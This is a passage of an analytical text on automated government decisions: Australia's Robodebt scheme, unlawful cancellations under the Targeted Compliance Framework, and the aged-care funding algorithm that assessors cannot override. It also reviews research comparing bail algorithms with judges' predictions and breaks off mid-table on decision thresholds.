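The Royal Commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued 470,000 incorrect debt notices, reported in July 2023 and found the scheme's method unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the Commission's conclusion that removing "the human element" at the outset was a key factor in the harm. The Commission also presented the scheme as an example of what can go wrong when people design a project without enough care or skill and suppress concerns about it.

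An official who opened the woman's file could have noticed that her benefit began when her wages stopped. But an official told to accept the average would also have arrived at $5,200. A human check would have helped only if the official was free to reject the average and look for better evidence.

### A discretion that never reached the code

Robodebt's rule was unlawful from the start. A coded rule in the Targeted Compliance Framework, another Australian welfare system, became unlawful because nobody updated the software after Parliament changed the law.

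The framework, introduced in 2018, penalises unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks such as job applications and appointments. People who miss a task without a valid reason can get a demerit, and those with enough demerits enter the "Penalty Zone". There, they lose one week's payment for a first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for a second. After a third, they lose the payment altogether and must wait four weeks, then reapply. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that the person had none, the software cancelled the payment automatically.

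Until April 2022 this matched the statute, under which the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment in these circumstances. An amendment then replaced "must" with "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, even if the person had no excuse. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

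In the style of the nationality program, the old rule was to cancel the payment if

- the person has persistently failed to meet their obligations, and
- the person has no reasonable excuse.

The new rule needed a third condition:

- an official has decided that cancellation is appropriate in this person's case.

Sergot and colleagues had used this kind of condition for the Secretary of State's discretion almost 40 years earlier. But nobody added it to the Australian system, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials did not consider the question themselves either. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the two agencies responsible made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. The system treated them all alike, even though Parliament had told officials to consider each person's circumstances.

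The omission stemmed at least partly from misunderstandings within the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy. DEWR believed the amendment merely brought the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the legal consequences of the new wording. Services Australia noticed the change and told DEWR in April 2021, while the bill was still in draft, that it was "critically important" to discuss the removal of "must". The agencies met four days later, and DEWR repeated that it did not intend to change any processes. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

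Routine checks didn't catch the error because they relied on the same assumption. DEWR tested its software against its "business rules", the specification that programmers work from, but could not show the Ombudsman that it also tested the software against the statute. If the specification is wrong, a program can pass every test against it and still produce unlawful decisions. Services Australia had a quality-checking system for finding decisions that lacked legal support, but that system was also based on the assumption that the automatic cancellations were lawful.

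Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations that July. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations at the first warning, but thought it should have acted without delay once it had the draft advice. People on very low incomes bore the risk while the department decided what to do.

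### Putting the cancellations right

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) reports that First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. At least 24% of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy.

DEWR chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if officials had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people and paid 604 of them A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each. If DEWR applied its own test correctly, about two-thirds of the 964 should never have lost their payments. This suggests that the missing condition would have changed most of the outcomes, though the estimate is rough because reviewers were reconstructing decisions up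 to three years later.

The Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. People who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of a cancellation had to make a separate claim, and some needed to find records from years before. In its first letter to them, DEWR did not explain when or why it had cancelled their payment.

The second report also shows how inconsistent inputs can undermine coded rules. Most people in the employment service deal with private companies called providers, which decide whether someone had a valid reason for missing a task and record the demerits. The Ombudsman found that officials overturned a high proportion of providers' decisions and that DEWR did too little about inconsistent ones. The software can count demerits the same way for everyone, but two people who miss the same appointment for the same reason may have different totals if their providers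 disagree about what counts as a valid reason.

The problems went beyond one missing condition. The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the whole computer system for DEWR in 2025 and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. Deloitte described the system as increasingly unstable and found that its logic did not match the policy or the legislation. Deloitte later corrected the review because some of its footnotes and references were wrong, according to DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*. These errors reduce confidence in the review, but the Ombudsman's finding on the cancellations does not depend on it.

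DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted the recommendations addressed to the department. Cancellations under the provision that went wrong are still on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026), the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, said he expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027. The government has promised human involvement in key parts of the process.

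Two other parts of the framework restarted on 26 October 2026, so DEWR can again cancel payments to people who fail to re-engage with employment services within four weeks, and suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work. In October, it also began inviting people to claim compensation. The 2022 law that introduced the discretion also required the secretary to establish safeguards for automated employment services, but these were still in draft in autumn 2026.

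Welfare groups opposed the restart in a joint statement, the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully* (2026). They say the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules it was about to bring back. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates from its own analysis that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. That is hundreds of times the number of people in the Ombudsman's investigation, which covered only one type of cancellation.

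### Who has the discretion now?

Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation moves discretion from officials who handle cases to people who design the systems. They describe three stages. In a *street-level bureaucracy*, officials meet applicants and judge each case, as the Dutch grant officials did. In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, officials still handle cases but work through fixed electronic forms and decision trees, which leave them less choice. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, the computer decides most cases, and the key people are the system analysts and software designers, who never see an applicant.

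Decision-making can shift from officials to computers without anyone planning it. When the Dutch grants department began to mechanise in the mid-1960s, computers only supported officials, for instance by storing records and printing decisions. But automating one step required the department to standardise others, and as the number of students grew, the computers took over more of the assessment.

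A coded rule can affect far more people than one official's decision. An official who reduced a girl's grant because she could sew affected one girl, but the choice to average incomes in Robodebt affected hundreds of thousands of people. However, a single coded rule is easier to find and correct than the private habits of 500 officials, provided somebody checks it. The traditional safeguards that Bovens and Zouridis list, such as a superior's signature, an internal objection and an appeal to a court, developed to control officials who decide individual cases, so an appeal may get one person's money back without changing the code.

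Zouridis and colleagues add that software can in turn influence the law. Governments sometimes adapt legal definitions so that computers can apply them, and the detailed rules that automation needs leave judges with less discretion too. Agencies also pass their results to one another. For example, the Dutch tax authority's figure for a person's income goes into a national database, which other agencies use to calculate means-tested benefits. A questionable choice about what counts as income can therefore affect decisions at agencies that did not make it.

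The Targeted Compliance Framework doesn't quite fit the theory that discretion moves from officials to system designers. Parliament gave officials the discretion, but for more than two years nobody exercised it, and the designers kept running the 2018 rule. Robodebt fits the theory better, because people chose to average incomes and built that choice into the scheme.

Officials may also keep more discretion than the theory suggests. Zouridis and colleagues cite Jorna and Wagenaar's 2007 study of two Dutch cases, which found that officials in system-level bureaucracies still had room to interpret and choose, but that the technology hid this discretion. For instance, officials may decide whether to enter Ms Varga's bonus, while the designers decide what the software does with it. Zouridis and colleagues limit their own argument to agencies that process large numbers of similar decisions, such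 as tax and benefits offices. They do not extend it to the police, schools or social work, where officials still deal with people in person, although they see some of the same trends there.

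## What happens when officials cannot change the computer's result?

Australia's Support at Home programme aims to help older people stay in their own homes instead of moving into residential care. Since 1 November 2025, software has determined how much home care the government will fund for each person and how urgent their case is. An assessor still interviews the person and records the facts, but neither the assessor nor the official who signs the decision can change the result, even if the assessor thinks it is wrong.

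### From the interview to the funding level

Assessors work for outside organisations, which hold five-year government contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a notice from Australia's national audit office (ANAO). Assessors use a structured questionnaire called the *Integrated Assessment Tool* (IAT), which covers physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. It contains 11 standard clinical instruments, and the assessor uses those that suit the person. The assessor enters the answers in an online portal or app, either directly or later from a paper form.

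One algorithm then calculates a funding level. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) described its three layers in internal documents released under freedom of information law. The first layer identifies what the person can and cannot do. The second assesses how well their existing help meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

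Suppose two widowers both need help to wash and dress. They would look alike in the first layer, but the second would separate them if one has a daughter who helps him every morning. The third might separate that man from another who has the same abilities and help but also has dementia.

The result can be one of eight funding levels, worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. It can also be a place in a separate programme of more basic help, or no ongoing support. The ANAO calls the algorithm rules-based, but a departmental official described its third layer as regression equations. Since the weights in a regression normally come from data, the tool seems to combine an expert system with a simple learned model.

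A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

| Question | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| Which instruments to use and what answers to record | The assessor |
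| Whether the person gets ongoing home support, and at what level | The first algorithm |
| How urgent the case is | The second algorithm |
| What goes into the support plan | The assessor and the older person, within the funding level |
| Whether to recommend short-term, end-of-life or residential care instead | The assessor, who may override the tool for this purpose |

A second official, the assessment delegate, makes the formal decision but has to accept the funding level and priority that the software calculated. The decision on both is therefore automated, although the process looks like one in which an official takes a tool's advice.

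The software still has an override function, which prompts assessors for a reason when they use it. The department told assessment organisations that it would monitor how often they used it. If the tool gives someone level 5, the assessor has to accept that even if level 6 seems right.

### The case for removing the override

The department's main argument was equal treatment. It told assessment organisations that people with similar characteristics and needs would receive the same funding, and that clear limits on overrides would produce "consistent and equitable outcomes".

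Judges vary widely in how they decide asylum and disability cases, which makes inconsistency a serious argument against letting officials override the computer's result. Home-care assessors work for different contractors and often meet an anxious family, so they are unlikely to all use an override in the same way. Some would probably raise the level of care out of sympathy, and families who argue well would gain most. Because the budget is limited, a higher level for one person can mean a longer wait for another.

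The previous arrangements had problems too. The Council of Elders (2026), which advises the government on aged care, noted widespread inequities. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports the minister's defence that the old system misallocated A$4 billion. But calculating that figure requires a standard for the correct allocation. If that standard was the new algorithm, the figure shows only that the two systems disagreed.

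The department also believed the law required it to limit overrides. Under the Aged Care Act 2024, officials must classify people by the criteria and methods in the rules made under the Act, and rule 81-10 contains the criteria for each level. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that rule 81-10 does not mention overriding. He sits on the committee that scrutinised the rules, and said nobody had suggested to its members that guidelines would forbid overrides.

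A rule that completely determines the result can exclude overrides without mentioning them. But an official acknowledged in October 2025 that the rules specified only the first two layers and left out the regression equations. Nobody could have worked out every person's level from the rules alone.

Removing the override makes funding uniform only if assessors enter the same answers for the same person. The Council of Elders warned in February 2026 that inconsistent training was leading to different assessments. Assessors who know how the algorithm works could also adjust their answers to get the level they think is right, much as Dutch officials did with early benefit software. Unlike an override, this would leave no written reason for anyone to check.

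### How good is the calculation?

*Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, an article in Open Forum, argues that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. This is true, but errors can also cancel. Suppose each instrument adds a score with a typical error of 2 points, and the errors are independent. The typical error of the total is then 2 × √11, or about 6.6 points, compared with 22 if every error ran in the same direction. If the instruments partly measure the same thing, the total can be more reliable, relative to its range, than any one of them.

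Errors matter most near the boundary between two levels, where a single point can change someone's funding. According to Open Forum, a one-level error raises or lowers a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

Open Forum's more important objection is that the algorithm predicts how much support experts thought each person would need after looking at that person's assessment answers. The best way to build such a tool would be to assess many people, record the care they need, and check whether that care leads to good outcomes. Open Forum found no public evidence that anyone had done this.

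These estimates are a proxy target. Combining many experts' estimates can remove much of the noise in their individual judgements, so the algorithm could well be more accurate than a typical expert who sees only the same answers. But an assessor in someone's home may notice something that the questionnaire does not ask about, which neither the algorithm nor the experts who scored the answers could take into account.

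The department's prepared reply to doubts about accuracy was that the algorithm used data from over 22,000 assessments. Assessors had carried these out in a three-month pilot that began in April 2023, and the consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the data. Fewer than 3% of participants completed some instruments, including the depression scale, probably because few met the criteria for them. Assessors also rarely used the cognitive tests until the department reminded them to partway through the pilot.

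Taylor Fry assessed whether the data were suitable for building a system that would run alongside funding assessments without determining the funding. It did not examine whether the system would be good enough to replace a human decision-maker, and it recommended running the system for a period without directly affecting funding. A large pilot can show how older people answer the questions, but collecting more answers doesn't establish how much care they need.

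Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, told a journalist that she felt "fury" at what it had become. In remarks that Scarr read to the Senate, she called the scoring algorithm simplistic and said that the worst thing the government did was to stop assessors overriding it. Her objection is informative because she supported structured assessment, but it is one designer's opinion and does not show how often the algorithm is wrong.

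### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, began investigating complaints about the tool in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He agreed with the department that current law does not allow assessors to replace the results, but wanted Parliament to change the law.

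He was scathing about how the department reached this position. Orange City Life quotes his finding that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created. He also said that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. This criticism challenges the department's main reason for limiting the override, which was consistency.

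Part of the problem was secrecy. In October 2025 a departmental official had written that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Anderson said the tool was a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. Both descriptions can be right, because an agency can keep part of a formula secret even if the formula is simple enough to inspect. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the programme began. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

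He also found that the department had not carried out two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry. The first was to explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms behind them, and give people a way to have the decisions reviewed. The second was to have a dedicated body check and audit such decisions.

The department also did not check whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Such checks matter more when nobody can override the result, because the assessor's answers largely determine it.

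Anderson made ten recommendations. The main one was to let assessment delegates override a result with their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Anderson also recommended clearer explanations of how to seek review, stronger audits, and a full review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm. The department "noted" the recommendation on overrides, which does not commit it to anything, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

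The inquiry did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Anderson said that many outcomes were inappropriate, but complaints don't measure what share of all results that represents. SocialMag describes one complaint, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite serious needs. The department cited the 2023 pilot and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

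### What the appeals show

An older person who disagrees with a result has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. By late March 2026, about 800 people had done so, according to Healthed. At the 2024–25 rate of 200,000 assessments a year, assessors would have completed about 83,000 in the programme's first five months, so about 1% would have led to a request for review.

This percentage is a poor guide to the error rate. Open Forum points out that people often do not know the reasoning behind their score, and that appealing can be cumbersome and stressful. Anyone who received too much funding also has little reason to complain.

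An Aged Care Guide article from around the time the Senate took up the issue in mid-2026 gives results for 541 review requests. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those they ruled on. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and the remaining 102 had no legal standing. The 59% rate is high, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and to persist. Some of the changes may also have corrected an assessor's answers rather than a fault in the algorithm.

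### Attempts to restore human judgement

Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* reports that in June 2026 the government gave people with motor neurone disease priority access to aged care. This corrected the problem consistently for that diagnosis but did not help people with other diseases that progress just as fast. Each further exception would need its own rule.

The Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock jointly sponsored a bill to restore the override, and the Senate passed it on 2 July. The bill would let qualified assessors change a result if they believed the tool had "under-identified" a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. It would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment (HelloCare,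 2026). The bill then stalled when the governing Labor Party moved to shut down debate.

Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised his own form of human oversight for contested decisions. On 16 October, the government announced a review process for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to begin in January 2027. Assessors would refer doubtful results to the department instead of changing them on the spot. Anderson doubted that this would be enough. The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

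A Senate committee recommended a stronger remedy in an interim report in November 2026. According to HeadTopics, its 19 recommendations included changing the law immediately to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. Labor senators reserved their position until the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

Australia may soon automate similar decisions about disabled people. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) is moving towards software that generates a person's budget after a needs assessment. A 2026 reform bill would also let computers make "evaluative determinations", meaning findings that require judgement. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported on 17 August that the Senate was likely to pass the bill that week with the Coalition's support.

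In aged care, the government replaced much of the official's judgement with fixed criteria and coded them into software. In the disability scheme, the law would still require an evaluative judgement, but a computer could make it. The software would have to apply somebody's definition of a broad standard or predict what officials would have decided. If that definition were not in the legislation, a disabled person could find it even harder than an IAT applicant to show that the result was wrong.

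### An override that corrects errors

Officials who are given an override may still be unable to use it. The British Parliament's human rights committee has argued that a person who reviews an automated decision must have enough information and independence to form their own view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. IAT assessors have met the applicant, so they may have enough information, but they do not have permission to act on their own view.

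An unrestricted power to change the result would bring back the problem the department wanted to solve. One way to limit it is to require the assessor to identify a relevant fact that the questionnaire missed or the algorithm gave too little weight, and to explain how it changes the care the person needs. For example, an assessor could cite a disease that will leave someone unable to walk within three months, but not a general feeling that the person deserves more.

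The override should also let assessors lower funding as well as raise it. Suppose the algorithm places 100 people out of 1,000 one level too low and another 100 one level too high. The levels are about A$9,600 apart on average, so correcting all 200 errors would have roughly no net cost. If assessors could only raise funding, as the Senate bill seems to provide, even perfect overrides would leave half of the errors uncorrected and add about A$960,000 a year to the cost. Parliament might accept that because too little care does more harm than too much, but it would then need to provide the money or accept longer queues.

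Who should make the final decision depends partly on how urgent the case is. A small central team would probably be more consistent than hundreds of assessors, which is a good argument for the government's planned review route. But someone with a fast-progressing disease may not be able to wait for a central review. A delegate could change that person's priority immediately and leave a disputed funding level to the central team, which would have to answer by a deadline.

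The department already monitors overrides to discourage them, and it could use the same records to find assessors who override far more or less often than colleagues with similar clients. When many assessors give the same good reason for overriding, the department could change the algorithm so that the next person with that condition doesn't need to find a sympathetic assessor.

The department could test whether overrides improve decisions by asking independent clinicians to reassess a random sample of people, some with overrides and some without. The clinicians would not see the original results. If the results after an override were usually closer to the clinicians' assessments than the algorithm's results were, that would support using overrides more widely. The department could also use the cases without overrides to estimate how often the algorithm is wrong, which the Ombudsman's inquiry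 did not try to do.

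## Do learned models predict better than officials?

Whether officials should be free to override a tool depends partly on whether the official or the tool makes fewer mistakes. This is easiest to check when a decision rests on a forecast that later events can confirm, so much of the research concerns bail. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and researchers can see whether those sent home return to court.

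An agency needs to ask whether a learned model predicts at all, whether it predicts better than the officials who now decide, and whether it predicts the right thing. A model may forecast arrests fairly well but less well than an experienced judge. Another model may forecast arrests better than the judge when the legal question is about something else.

### How well do the scores predict?

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure when the event is rare. If 5% of defendants reoffend, a model that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time.

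Researchers therefore usually report the *AUC*, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose the heating agency scores five claims. The two overpaid claims score 0.50 and 0.20, and the three correct ones score 0.30, 0.14 and 0.10. Of the six possible pairs of an overpaid claim and a correct one, the overpaid claim scores higher in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking 1.

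The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the agency halved all five scores, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the scores would no longer match the real frequency of overpayment, so they would not be *calibrated*. Calibration isn't enough either, because a model that gave all five claims a score of 0.40 would be perfectly calibrated (two of the five were overpaid) but wouldn't help the agency choose which to review first.

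*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) brings together several reviews of criminal-justice tools. Six pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Nine sentencing tools ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82, but only from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. An older analysis of 68 studies found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general and 0.72 for violent offending. So the tools generally predict better than chance, but given one person who reoffends and one who does not, a tool with an AUC of 0.7 ranks the wrong person as riskier about three times in ten. Very few of the studies report calibration, although a judge who reads "30% risk" is relying on about 30% of people with that score reoffending.

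Even a high AUC does not show that a model would improve decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about its own model of New York bail cases, which had an AUC of 0.707. The improvement also depends on how well judges already rank defendants, so even a weak model could help judges who released people at random, while an excellent one couldn't help judges whose ranking was already perfect.

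### The outcomes nobody sees

Psychologists began comparing formulas with experts decades ago. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes a classic example in which professors gave each applicant for graduate study an overall rating. The sum of an applicant's standardised grades, test scores and college rigour predicted first-year performance better than the professors' ratings did.

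More recently, researchers conducted an online study in which 400 people read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, the participants were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. But the participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in studies without this feedback.

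Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the early comparisons largely ignored missing outcomes. A university has first-year grades only for the students it admitted, and a court knows how defendants behave on release only if a judge released them. This is called the *selective labels* problem because officials' own decisions select which cases have a "label", or recorded outcome.

Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records, so a model gives them all the same score. The judge can also see things that the records leave out, and uses them to decide whom to jail:

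| Judge's decision | Defendants | Would miss court if free | Outcome on record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 60 | 6 (10%) | Yes |
| Jail | 40 | 20 (50%) | No |
| **Total** | **100** | **26 (26%)** | |

The 40 people the judge jailed included 20 of the 26 defendants who would have missed court. A model trained on the recorded outcomes would learn that the defendants have a 10% risk of missing court. A researcher who used it to simulate releasing everyone would expect 10 missed court dates instead of 26, and might conclude that the judge had jailed 40 people for little benefit. If the judge had chosen the 40 at random, the records would look the same, but 10% would have been about right for everyone.

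Researchers also have to know what the judge was trying to achieve. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may have seen it clearly and thought jailing the defendant would be worse. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because the judge's task is narrow. In New York, the law told judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court.

### Strict and lenient judges in New York

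The study used data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on defendants whom judges had released. The model used *boosted decision trees*, which combine many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it.

To get around selective labels, the study compared judges of different leniency who heard similar cases. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the release rate for the next fifth was 6.6 percentage points lower. Since both groups had much the same mix of defendants, the stricter group must have jailed some people of the kind that the lenient group released.

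The researchers started with the people whom the lenient judges had released, because they knew how those people had behaved. They then simulated jailing those with the highest scores until the release rate fell to that of the stricter judges. This meant they didn't have to guess how anyone in jail would have behaved if released.

The second group of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. The model could have reduced them by 20.1% with the same increase in jailing, or by 9.9% with an increase of only 2.8 points. It would have drawn all the extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, whereas the judges drew only a third of theirs from that group. The comparison would overstate the model's advantage if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risks that don't appear in the records, though the researchers found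 evidence against this.

The researchers also simulated a larger change, in which the model re-ranked all defendants. This meant releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate their behaviour from that of released people with similar records. At the same release rate, using the model would have cut missed court dates by about 25%. Alternatively, it could have reduced the number of people jailed by about 42% with no increase in missed court dates. It could do this while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The results were similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see that was missing from the model's data.

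These gains are estimates of what would have happened if every judge had followed the model exactly. They also come from a system that New York changed substantially in 2019. On the other hand, the model was compared with judges who already had recommendations from a six-item checklist.

Noise seems to explain part of the judges' poor performance. The researchers trained a second model to predict what judges would decide, and simulated releasing defendants in the order it ranked them. This imitation did better than the judges. If judges had usually departed from their habits because they noticed something important, the imitation should have done worse.

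Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, tested the same records with weaker assumptions. For each of the 25 busiest judges, they asked whether accurate predictions could explain the judge's decisions, allowing for any private information and for preferences about a defendant's race, age or type of charge. Accurate predictions could not explain the decisions of at least 20% of the judges, who reacted too little to differences in risk. However, the test could count deliberate mercy as a prediction mistake if a judge cared about something else, such as a defendant's family circumstances.

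Good evidence shows that some judges mispredict, but that doesn't mean a given model would predict better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an analysis of a bail trial in Wisconsin, in which a simpler tool's recommendations were needlessly harsh more often than the decisions judges made alone.

### When judges overrule the algorithm

The New York judges never saw the researchers' model, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who saw an algorithm's advice and could reject it. The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

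The city's tool gave points for factors such as age at first arrest, past convictions and pending charges. It converted the points to two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

A judge who overrides the tool may simply want to release more people than it recommends. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the *misconduct rate* among those defendants (the share who missed court or were arrested again) with the expected rate among the 80% the algorithm ranked safest.

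Some of the people whom the algorithm ranked safest had gone to jail, so selective labels were a problem here too. The researchers again relied on nearly random assignment. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, fitted a line to the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where the estimated misconduct rate was 14.7%. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would perform at each release rate.

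On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

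The judges released 83% of defendants, and the misconduct rate among those released was 15.9%. That amounts to about 132 cases of misconduct for every 1,000 defendants, including those detained. Releasing everyone would lower the rate to an estimated 14.7% but raise the number of cases to about 147 per 1,000, because more defendants would be free.

The main result held when the researchers looked only at missed court dates, only at new arrests or only at violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so luck does not explain the differences between them.

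### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues compared judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with the rest, whom they called high-skill. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. They did not differ significantly in experience, sex, race or political affiliation. Police work was the only background factor that mattered, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

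The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

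The weaker judges also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often used conditions such as drug treatment and supervision, which may have addressed the reasons people get into trouble.

Finally, the researchers looked at how judges ruled after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

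These explanations are less certain than the main result because they rest on comparisons within a small group of judges. The study is also a poor guide to officials who know more about the person they are assessing. Judges in this city generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and took place by video. An Australian aged-care assessor who has interviewed someone at home is more likely to learn something the algorithm missed.

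An agency that wants to keep only the good overrides can't tell from officials' CVs which officials will make them. Track records would help, but even with hundreds of cases per judge, the estimates for individuals were mostly too imprecise to rely on. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the most useful facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as what a defendant can afford to pay.

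### What should the model predict?

Many criminal-justice tools use a new arrest as a proxy for reoffending. But many crimes never lead to an arrest, and the number that do depends partly on where the police patrol. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* used convictions instead, so that police suspicion alone could not mark someone as a reoffender. But its model misses crimes that nobody detected or proved, and it may still reflect policing, because people have to be caught before a court can convict them.

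Child protection agencies want to know which children are in danger, but their files record which children they removed from home. Suppose two districts each receive reports about 1,000 children, of whom 100 are in serious danger. Caseworkers remove 60 of the 100 in the first district and 30 in the second. A model trained on removals would give children an average risk of 6% in the first district and 3% in the second, although the danger is the same, because its predictions would reflect how caseworkers act as well as how dangerous homes are.

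Testing the model on later removals would not reveal the mistake, because the scores would look well calibrated as long as caseworkers kept their habits. The model could even strengthen those habits if high scores led caseworkers to investigate and remove more children in the first district.

The choice of what to predict can matter even when the data are good. Kleinberg and colleagues mainly trained their model to predict missed court dates, as New York law required. They estimate that a model trained to predict violent crime instead could have cut murders, rapes and robberies by defendants awaiting trial by 57% without jailing more people. A legislature should decide whether bail should serve that purpose.

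Some decisions involve more than predicting a single event. A criminal sentence is meant to punish and deter as well as to prevent reoffending, so a model can forecast reoffending better than a judge without producing better sentences. Coglianese lists a well-defined objective as one of the preconditions for using machine learning in government.

### Who should choose the threshold?

A risk score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold. Suppose that jailing a person who would have come to court is k times as bad as releasing one who doesn't. If a defendant's risk of missing court is p, the expected harm from release is p and the expected harm from jail is k(1 − p). Jail is the lesser harm when

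p > k / (1 + k)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.8 if needless jailing is four times as bad. The same formula shows the values behind a threshold that an agency has already chosen. The heating agency reviews claims that score above 0.30, which makes sense if it considers a missed overpayment a little over twice as bad as a needless review. Data can't establish whether that ratio is right. The calculation requires calibrated scores, so an agency that knows only its model's AUC can't use it.

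Thresholds also affect groups differently. Suppose that a tool flags people as likely to reoffend, and that in each of two groups it catches 60% of those who do and is right about 60% of those it flags:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
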